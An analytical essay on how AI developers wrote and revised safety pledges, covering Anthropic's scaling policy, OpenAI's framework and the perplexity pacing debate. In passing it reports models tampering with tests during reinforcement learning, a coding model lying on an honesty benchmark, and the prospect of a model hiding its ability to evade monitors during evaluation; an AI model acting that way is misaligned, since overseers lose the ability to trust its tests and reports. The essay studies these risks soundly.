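The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could act on their own to a limited degree. It was too early to define ASL-4, so Anthropic promised to do part of the work later: "We commit to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models."

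The deadline for defining ASL-4 and its tests depended on how capable Anthropic's models became. If a model triggered the ASL-3 tests before that work was done, Anthropic had to stop training.

The 2023 policy also committed Anthropic to testing a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training techniques. Anthropic designed the tests to leave a sixfold margin, triggering when a model had reached one sixth of the dangerous level. A model that narrowly missed the trigger could grow fourfold before its next test and still be at only two thirds of that level. But this works only if someone can tell how far a given test score is from real danger. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin because, according to its change log, the science of evaluations was not mature enough for anyone to say how large the margin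 should be. It also stopped specifying the tests in advance and instead required an affirmative case that each model was far enough from the thresholds.

On March 31, 2025, Anthropic dropped the promise about ASL-4 as well. It explained that dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model can be close to the threshold for biology and far from the one for AI research, so it may not be clear when the company has "reached" a level. Anthropic agreed instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

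Less than two months later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. That day, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) reported that the company had released the model without defining ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but pointed out that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the current policy did not contain.

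Both sides were partly right. Anthropic had written the thresholds, and it concluded before the launch that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 safeguards. But a threshold is much easier to write than a test for it, and the 2023 promise had emphasized the test. The explanation about levels is reasonable, but it does not explain why Anthropic dropped the promise altogether. The company could have promised, separately for biology and AI research, to publish tests for the next threshold before a model reached the current one.

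### Safeguards for a threshold that Anthropic could not rule out

By the time Opus 4 was ready, Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on the company. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, it had to apply the stronger safeguards if a model reached the threshold for significantly helping novices with biological and similar weapons, or if it had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below that threshold.

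Anthropic had some measurements, but a trial on acquiring biological weapons could not show whether Opus 4 was above or below the company's limit of acceptable risk. The online primer *Claude 4* reports that the control group scored 25% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, each plus or minus 13 percentage points. That is an uplift of 2.53 times, below the limit of 2.8. But if both scores were off by the full 13 points in opposite directions, the true uplift could be as low as about 1.3 times or as high as about 6.3.

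Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two further reasons for caution. Opus 4 was clearly better than the previous model at some of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company was not claiming to know the model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out."

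With a fixed cut-off of 2.8, Opus 4 would have passed on this one trial. The "cannot rule out" standard was stricter than that cut-off because uncertainty counted against the model. Even under that standard, the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, launched at the same time with an uplift of 1.70 times, kept the ASL-2 safeguards.

One weakness of the standard is that outsiders cannot easily check whether a company has drawn the line between "close enough" and "far enough" consistently. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg asked exactly how Anthropic had reached its conclusion about Opus 4, and whether such tests measure the risk at all.

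The safeguards were substantial. Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous material, at first limited to biological weapons. It paid outsiders to find ways around them. It also added more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights, since a thief would have to move very large files.

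These protections began as a provisional precaution and became normal practice. Anthropic said that it might remove them if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but that study never settled the question. Nine months later, the company had kept the safeguards, although it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. When it released Claude Opus 5 in 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat the model as having" the ability to help with known chemical and biological weapons, and it applied the same protections again.

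Two things made this promise easier to keep. Anthropic had started preparing the safeguards after its previous model, before it knew whether it would need them, so applying them did not delay the launch by months. It had also made the standard easier to meet. About a week before the launch, it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee with access to the weights, from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that the relevant danger came much more from many people getting around the model's protections than from one employee stealing the model. That may be correct, but a change so close to the deadline looks like lowering the standard in order to meet it.

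OpenAI faced a similar decision that year. METR quotes OpenAI's assessment that models like its deep research agent, before any safety measures, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for users. It treated the model as having High capability in biology and applied the matching safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

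OpenAI's framework did not clearly require this. The duty applies to models that "reach" the High threshold, so the company could have argued that it began only once there was proof that a model had reached it. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, and did so again in August 2026, when it paused some work on its Astra model.

### A condition that depended on an unmeasured ability

OpenAI read its framework less cautiously in February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as High in cybersecurity. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026), argues that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this rating should also have triggered safeguards against misaligned behavior by the model itself. Gallagher draws on work by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to, and violations of, AI companies'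 safety policies.

OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards". Much later in the report, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the misalignment safeguards were meant only for models that also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI also said that it had no robust way to evaluate this ability.

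OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that cannot work alone for long is less able to cause severe harm by itself, however good it is at hacking. But long-range autonomy is one of OpenAI's "Research Categories", which the company does not track closely. If the safeguards depend on a capability that OpenAI has no robust way to test, its models could keep improving without the safeguards ever becoming due.

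The framework also lists a lack of autonomous capability among the possible safeguards against a misaligned model. This suggests that OpenAI should have to show that the model lacks autonomy before relying on that safeguard. Without a test, neither OpenAI nor its critics could show whether the model lacked autonomy, which favoured whichever side did not have the burden of proof. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and the AI safety researcher Steven Adler both found the wording unambiguous, but that no independent body could settle the matter before the release.

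Even when a commitment's condition can be measured, a developer can dispute which models it covers. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater when a model carries out tasks by itself.

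Google had a similar dispute in February 2026. It had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". An updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that the existing ones for Gemini 3 Pro applied. It later said it had also done further safety evaluations. Google still decided what counted as a new model, even though the increase was easy to measure.

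### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic made its largest revision on February 24, 2026, before any of its higher thresholds had taken effect. The table compares the main commitments in the earlier versions with those in version 3.0.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would not train or deploy a model without safeguards that kept risks acceptable | Anthropic will delay only in limited cases, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors |
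| Known biological and chemical weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Anthropic keeps these or improves them |
| Protecting weights from the most capable states | Anthropic would need stronger security at higher thresholds | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | At the lower of two thresholds, Anthropic would explain how it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level | One higher threshold, tied to security, monitoring and reporting goals |
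| Reporting | Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | A report on the overall risk every three to six months, and a public roadmap of safety goals |

The pause had always had exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing toward catastrophe. GovAI explains that the second version widened this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic had previously promised strong measures that it could relax if competitors did less. In Version 3.0 it promises weaker measures that it will strengthen in certain circumstances. It kept the strict burden of proof, under which a developer must make a strong argument that its models are safe, mainly in the policy's industry recommendations, which it does not promise to follow.

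Besides the ambiguous tests and unfavorable politics, Anthropic's announcement gave a third reason for the change: one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, an early proponent of if-then commitments, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) explains that the original plan assumed models would cross a single line, early enough to stop a company from imposing serious risk and late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act. In practice, there was a wide gap between the point where a company could no longer show that a model was safe and the point where it could show that the model was dangerous. Karnofsky expected Anthropic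 to spend a long time in that gap, and thought that if it paused alone during that time, other developers and governments would see it as crying wolf.

Anthropic was able to apply the safeguards for known biological weapons while it remained in the gap. But many people understood the next thresholds to require protection from state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross them within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have done the company enormous damage.

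This also affected the assessments. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions. His account is useful evidence because companies rarely admit to such pressure, but it also supports the change he wanted. When a test cannot give a clear answer, someone has to judge whether the system has the capability, and everyone involved has a reason to prefer "no" if a "yes" would have very burdensome consequences.

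### Was the old promise binding?

Critics objected less to the new policy's contents than to how Anthropic had described the old one. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. The commenter argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

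Karnofsky replied that he had always expected the policy to change a great deal, and that people who claimed to have relied on it gave few specifics. He also wrote that Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. That claim is hard to reconcile with the narrow emergency exception of 2023. Readers also had good reason to take the promise as unilateral, because in a statement for the British government that year, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the commitment to pause perhaps its most notable aspect.

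Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He is not a neutral judge, because he works for the company. One commenter noted that he also stands to gain a great deal, through his marriage, if it goes public.

Other reviewers were milder. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but credited the company with admitting this openly before breaking them. GovAI's view was rather negative at first but became more positive, mainly because of the new risk reports, which also cover some models used only internally. It still worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without publishing similar reports.

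The missing measure was one cause of the change, but probably not the largest, and it is unclear how much a better test would have prevented. The policy document attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which a cautious developer slows down and less careful ones set the pace. A perfect test might have reduced that problem, since clear proof of danger would have given governments a stronger reason to restrain everyone, but it would not have removed it. Anthropic would still have faced security requirements that it could not meet and competitors that had not promised to wait.

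### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. The threshold for automated AI research was a doubling of the expected rate of progress. By November, it applied whether the company had observed such a speed-up or only expected it.

Anthropic had already been relying on judgement in this area. In February it acknowledged that it was increasingly difficult, and partly subjective, to rule out that a model had crossed its older, lower threshold. When it released Opus 5 later in the year, it decided that the model did not cross the newer threshold. It wrote that Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers, and had not caused an acceleration dramatic enough to meet the threshold.

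On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR had published its own uncertain estimate of the acceleration five days earlier.

A forecast is a reasonable trigger for a risk that could grow quickly, because safeguards take time to build and may not be ready if a company waits until it has measured a doubling. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a test. Two careful teams could make different forecasts from the same data, and Anthropic's forecast depends partly on models it has not released. A less cautious company could use the same freedom to forecast nothing unusual.

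The declaration also required much less of Anthropic than it would have a year earlier. GovAI notes that the threshold in version 3.0 matches Anthropic's earlier definition of its highest level of AI research ability. According to Karnofsky, declaring that a model had reached that level would have required a pause or slowdown under the old policy. Under version 3.0, the declaration led to security research, detailed logging of AI development, alignment assessments, stronger internal testing, and risk reports with outside review. Anthropic had already set several of these as goals in its roadmap.

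Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about risk once the consequences were less severe. The November declaration fits that prediction, but it also means Anthropic removed the commitment to pause less than nine months before that commitment would probably have applied. The candor may have a simpler explanation, since a company selling shares has legal reasons not to mislead investors about its own assessments.

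### Who had to prove what

The next table groups the main cases by how the developer responded. For each case, it shows what someone had to prove under the commitment's wording and what the developer would have had to do.

| Response | Case | Burden of proof | Duty at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied the safeguard anyway | Anthropic, biology, May 2025 | Anthropic had to show that the model was well below the threshold | Safeguards that it had already prepared |
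| Applied the safeguard anyway | OpenAI, biology, July 2025 | Unclear, since the duty applied to models that "reach" the threshold | Safeguards against misuse before release |
| Read the condition as unmet | OpenAI, long-range autonomy, February 2026 | Disputed | Safeguards against misalignment |
| Rewrote the commitment | Anthropic, ASL-4 tests, March 2025 | Anthropic had to produce the tests | No further training until it had them |
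| Rewrote the commitment | Anthropic, version 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic had to show that risks were acceptable | A pause, potentially for years |
| Used judgement in place of a test | Anthropic, AI research, November 2026 | Anthropic's own expectation was enough | Mostly work that it already planned |

When the evidence was unclear, the outcome depended on who had the burden of proof. Anthropic had to show that Opus 4 was well below the threshold and could not, so the new safeguards applied. If critics had needed to show that the model was dangerous, they would have failed too, and Anthropic could have launched it with the old safeguards. OpenAI's wording gave the company more discretion, which it used cautiously for biology and less cautiously for autonomy, so no one could have predicted its decisions from the framework alone.

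A strict burden of proof was not enough to keep a commitment in place when meeting it would have been very expensive. Anthropic kept the strict rule for biology, where it had the safeguards ready, and rewrote the promises that could have stopped its training. The rule that worked best in May 2025 was also the one most likely to force a long pause later, because a developer that must prove safety can't do so once its tests become inconclusive. These are only six cases from two companies, and they differed in other ways, including the political climate. Still, it would be a mistake to expect the wording of the 2025 rule to produce the same result for a safeguard that nobody knows how to build.

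### The case for changing a promise

Anthropic's best argument for revising its commitments is that some of its early promises made its safety work worse. In 2023 it promised to test its models every three months. By October 2024 it had found that this schedule led its teams to run tests often instead of improving them, so it changed the interval to six months. Anyone who wants better measurement should welcome that change, because the company replaced one number with another and gave a specific reason from experience.

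Karnofsky thinks the promise on security led Anthropic to hire more security staff and put a lot of effort into protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. But he worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. Employees also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it required security that could stop even a sophisticated colleague with authorized access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available.

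More generally, he argues that a rigid promise helps only if those who made it predicted the future correctly. If they did not, employees may follow the rule's wording but ignore its purpose, and people who find the rule unreasonable may turn against safety work in general. He would rather set ambitious but achievable goals and accept public embarrassment as the penalty for missing them. His main example of success is Anthropic's classifiers against biological misuse, a difficult goal that the company turned out to be able to reach. He believes Anthropic would not have made them so robust without its policy.

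GovAI compares three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, which in the company's view would have cost it its influence over safety. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have given it a reason to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures. GovAI prefers the last option, partly because it had never thought a pause was likely.

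This argument is convincing about promises that no company would keep, but it is weaker as a defense of revision in general, because the people who made a promise in ignorance also decide what they have since learned. Anthropic dropped its promise about ASL-4 tests less than two months before the promise would have mattered, and narrowed its security standard about a week before applying it. Each change had a plausible reason, but the timing makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic had learned something or was doing what was convenient. The UN also dropped indicators when a deadline arrived, but governments had to approve the changes in public, and some objected. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the company's board approves them after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up to oversee it.

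## Is a rough measure better than none?

A rough measure helps when it leads people to examine a model more closely, but does harm when it is the only basis for deciding what a developer may do. OpenAI and Anthropic argued over one such measure in November and December 2026 and published enough data to show where it works and where it misleads.

The argument grew out of a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow development together. A German report on the debate, KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), notes that the essay left open the obvious question of how anyone would measure the pace.

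On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wanted companies to promise not to cross "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" until they understood their models better and had better monitoring tools. He did not specify what the first limit should be.

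Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, turned the idea into a company proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how far AI may exceed people, which could loosen as safety methods improved, and they wanted developers to prove their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, more bluntly called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

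That is a little harsh, because OpenAI had a target (keeping people in control) and an indicator. But it lacked a cut-off and a method that every company could use.

### What perplexity measures

Developers train a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous amount of text. During reinforcement learning (RL), it practices tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for good results. Perplexity measures only what the model learned in pretraining.

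To calculate it, a tester takes a text that the model has not seen and looks up the probability, p, that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The pretraining loss is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Here is an invented example for the sentence "The kettle began to boil", starting after "The":

| Next token | Probability the model gave it | −ln p |
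|---|---|---|
| kettle | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| began | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| to | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| boil | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The last column adds up to about 4.61, so the loss is 4.61 ÷ 4 = 1.15 and the perplexity is 3.16. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about three equally likely words. If a better model gave "kettle" a probability of 0.20 and the other three words the same probabilities as before, the loss would fall to 0.98 and the perplexity to 2.66.

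OpenAI measures the loss on a collection of its own source code and publishes it as "log-perplexity". *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists values including about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70.

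### The case for using it

As models improve, loss stays useful for longer than most AI tests. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a set of exam-style questions on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score can hardly go above 93%. Loss also has a lower limit, because nobody can predict a text perfectly, but OpenAI's values were still falling quickly in 2026. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks became obsolete.

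Loss is also continuous, so small improvements show up. And testers don't need to write new tasks or pay skilled people to attempt them, which METR has to do each time models become too capable for its existing tests.

A developer can also calculate the loss during pretraining, before the model has learned to work as an agent. A test of the finished model comes too late to stop the training run.

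Finally, tracking loss does not require guessing which dangerous skill will appear next. Pachocki sees pretraining as the source of a general intelligence that other techniques mostly harness, so he would rather track that source than each skill. But nobody can tell from a loss of 0.70 what the model can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. OpenAI also wants limits relative to people, and no point on the perplexity scale corresponds to human ability.

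### Kaplan's three objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and published Anthropic's own loss curve. But he saw three problems with basing a limit on loss.

His first objection is that loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. Kaplan set OpenAI's published losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. The values below are the ones that a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), took from his essay:

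| Model, in order of release | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on the index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3, yet scores 12 points below it. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. If a cap had barred models with a loss below 0.89, OpenAI could have released o3, the most capable model in the table, but not GPT-4.5.

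These figures need some care because outsiders cannot check the index. It is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's public *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. According to public notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

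Public data support Kaplan's point, though. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss on OpenAI's chart, even though they were released almost three years apart. Anyone watching only the loss would have thought progress had nearly stopped while it was speeding up.

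Kaplan, quoted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A low loss shows that a model is at least fairly capable, but a model with a higher loss may be capable too.

The second objection is that developers could game the number. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, Kaplan argues that a developer could, at almost no cost, change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. For instance, it might leave some source code out of the training data until after the measurement, then train the model on it.

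This is a serious problem because a cap would reverse the usual incentive. Researchers came to trust loss as a measure while they were trying to lower it, and a low loss is hard to fake. A developer near the cap would want a higher loss, which is easy to get by predicting text badly on purpose.

The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning (RL), which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. In RL, a model learns whatever earns the reward. If a coding exercise rewards any program that passes the tests, a model may learn to tamper with the tests. Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments, and Kaplan reported evidence that flawed ones had contributed to some recent incidents.

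This last objection is plausible, but it is the hardest to weigh. Companies were already investing heavily in RL without any cap, and nobody knows how much further a cap would push them. A second limit, on RL itself, might reduce the problem.

The two scientists disagree less than the headlines suggested. Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan objected mainly to using loss on its own. Kaplan also wants to measure the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

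### Comparing one company with another

A shared limit also needs numbers that are comparable across companies, and published losses are not. Each developer measures loss on its own data and has its own way of dividing text into tokens. GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

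The loss depends partly on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose a second model splits "kettle" in the earlier sentence into "ket" and "tle" but predicts the sentence exactly as well, giving the words after "The" the same combined probability of 1 in 100. The total is still 4.61, but the tester now divides it by five tokens instead of four, so the loss is 0.92 instead of 1.15 and the second model looks considerably better than it is.

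Even one company's series can have this problem. OpenAI changed its tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentioned a concern that the chart may not correct for the change. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was partly an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but thought it possible, since OpenAI admits using only a small amount of test data.

Statisticians could fix part of this by scoring every model on a common text, per byte. *Welcome to December 6, 2026* (Wissner-Gross, 2026) describes a similar attempt by outsiders, who turned the published curves into a league table within hours. One person ranked companies by how well their models predicted parliamentary speeches. A common text would still need protection, because a developer could train on it to look good or avoid similar material to look bad. The league tables are also slightly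 worrying, because people immediately took a number meant to help companies slow down and used it to see who was winning.

Staff at METR were fairly positive about OpenAI's idea. Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to track and build limits around in many possible schemes. A colleague who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally, was unsure it was the right metric for pacing. Tenobrus nevertheless thought it much better than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. Mowshowitz thought perplexity missed "at least half the picture" and would be hard to regulate, but he found it highly useful and wanted every leading developer to publish its scores. He was content to start by comparing each company's models only with its own earlier ones.

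### When a proxy replaces the target

The exchange over perplexity supports the view of the national statistician who preferred a disputed figure on sustainable agriculture to none. In early November, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they wanted to pace AI development. Their disagreement about how far pretraining reflects what a model can do became clear only after Pachocki proposed a number.

The number also led Anthropic to release information. On November 30, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had not named a concrete alternative metric. This was slightly unfair, because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had set out three measures in September, including how much of the company's research AI performs, though it offered them to inform the public, not as limits. Four days after the complaint, and twelve days after Pachocki's essay,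 Kaplan named his alternatives and published a loss curve going back to 2023. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the curve included three unreleased models, and the one from November was far more capable than anything Anthropic was selling.

The case against the statistician is Goodhart's law. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it to control something. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Kaplan's last two objections are both examples. In one, a developer changes the number without changing the model, and in the other, it respects the number but moves its effort to where nobody is measuring.

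A proxy can also stop tracking its target even when nobody is trying to evade it. Before perplexity, the usual proxy for a model's capability was the computing power used to train it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that laws in several countries assumed larger-scale pretraining was the path to more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to other methods. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some of the most advanced, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A rule that started at 10²⁶ would have missed them, even if Anthropic wasn't trying to avoid a rule when it made its training more efficient.

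The statistician and Goodhart are talking about different uses of a number. She wanted a figure to argue about, which people can do while they improve it. Goodhart's problem arises once something valuable depends on the figure, as funding sometimes did under the Millennium Development Goals.

So much depends on whether the developer still has a duty after it meets the number. If a company needs only a loss above 0.70 to continue, the proxy has replaced the target, and it could mislead as badly as counting broadband subscriptions to track scientific cooperation. If the company must show in any case that people can monitor its model, and the loss only determines when, the target still applies. OpenAI's proposal leans toward the second approach, because it would make the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But perplexity cannot measure that, so someone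 would have to test monitoring separately.

People also need a second measure to notice that a proxy has failed. Kaplan could show that loss did not reflect the progress from GPT-4o to o3 only because he had an index to compare it with. If every company had agreed to track only loss, the figures would have looked reassuring.

### Why an alarm can be rougher than a limit

A developer can use a proxy as an alarm, which requires it to investigate, or as a limit, which it may not cross. An alarm only has to be right when it goes off, but a limit also has to be right about every model it permits, because those models may go ahead. Loss gives a lower bound on capability, so it can support an alarm, but it cannot show that a model within the limit is safe.

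Kaplan's figures allow a rough test of this. Suppose OpenAI had promised, starting from GPT-4o, to investigate any model whose loss was at least 0.02 below the company's previous best or whose index score was at least 5 points above the company's previous best. These thresholds are invented.

| Model | Alarm on loss | Alarm on the index | Under a cap on loss at 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | No | Yes, up 15.5 points | Allowed |
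| GPT-4.5 | Yes, down 0.028 | No | Forbidden |
| o3 | No | Yes, up 6.5 points | Allowed |

Each model sets off exactly one alarm. The loss alarm flags the model with the stronger pretraining, and the index flags both reasoning models. Under the cap, OpenAI could have released the two most capable models without further checks. This is a small test with thresholds chosen in hindsight, but it shows how two flawed measures used as alarms can each flag models the other misses, even when one of them would fail badly as a limit.

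Mistakes also do less harm with an alarm than with a cap. A false alarm over GPT-4.5 would have led to some extra testing, while the cap would have meant abandoning an expensive model that was less capable than one already on sale.

A proxy can therefore work as an alarm under fairly modest conditions:

- A worrying reading usually means that something has changed that is worth investigating.
- The developer measures it in the same way each time, even if other companies measure it differently.
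- The reading arrives before the decision it is supposed to inform.
- Nobody treats a quiet reading as evidence of safety.
- Investigating costs the developer so little that evading the alarm is not worth the trouble.

A measure used to set a limit has to meet much stricter requirements. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, worked out requirements for a different proxy, the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Restricting it should substantially slow AI progress, even if companies adjust or relabel their work to get around the rule, and reasonable experts should largely agree on what counts. They would rather restrict some harmless work than fail to restrict work that speeds up AI progress. Loss does poorly on all of this. A developer can shift its effort to reinforcement learning or deliberately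 worsen its score, and experts cannot yet compare scores from different companies.

Kaplan's alternatives are not obviously ready to serve as limits either. A capability index covers what a model learns in RL, but the result comes only after training, and a developer that wanted a low score could test the model in a way that doesn't show its full ability. Testing whether a model can evade monitoring comes closest to measuring what OpenAI says it wants to protect, but a model that can evade its monitors might also hide that ability during the test.

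Amodei chose a limit that does not depend on measuring capability. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei announced in a second essay on November 30 that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. He also delayed the pretraining of the company's next model by at least six weeks. Days are easy to count and hard to fake, and a waiting period applies however the model acquired its abilities. But the number of days is also a proxy, because Anthropic would satisfy the rule whether it spent the two weeks testing carefully or doing nothing. Someone also has to decide which models count as "frontier".

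An alarm can also become a limit by accident if the investigation it triggers is too disruptive. A developer has little reason to avoid an investigation that takes a week, but if it takes six months and delays a launch, the developer has nearly as much reason to avoid triggering it as it would to stay under a cap. The people who judge the reading will then feel the pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

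## How should a pledge be written when its measure does not yet exist?

When nobody can yet measure the danger a pledge covers, the developer should promise to apply a safeguard until someone has ruled that danger out. The UN did nearly the reverse with its SDG indicators, replacing or deleting any that still had no measurement method at the deadline. That rule made sense for development statistics, but AI differs from them in ways that limit what a developer can copy from the UN.

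### Where the SDG comparison breaks down

The SDG statisticians worked under the UN Statistical Commission, which could settle their disagreements. The IAEG-SDGs describes the Commission as the apex of the global statistical system, and governments accept it as the place to agree on indicators. AI has no such body. The Frontier Model Forum represents companies, the European Union's AI Office has authority only over models on the European market, and METR has expertise but no power to impose a method. Anthropic would like third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough, but acknowledges that no well-established organizations or procedures exist even for reviewing its own risk reports.

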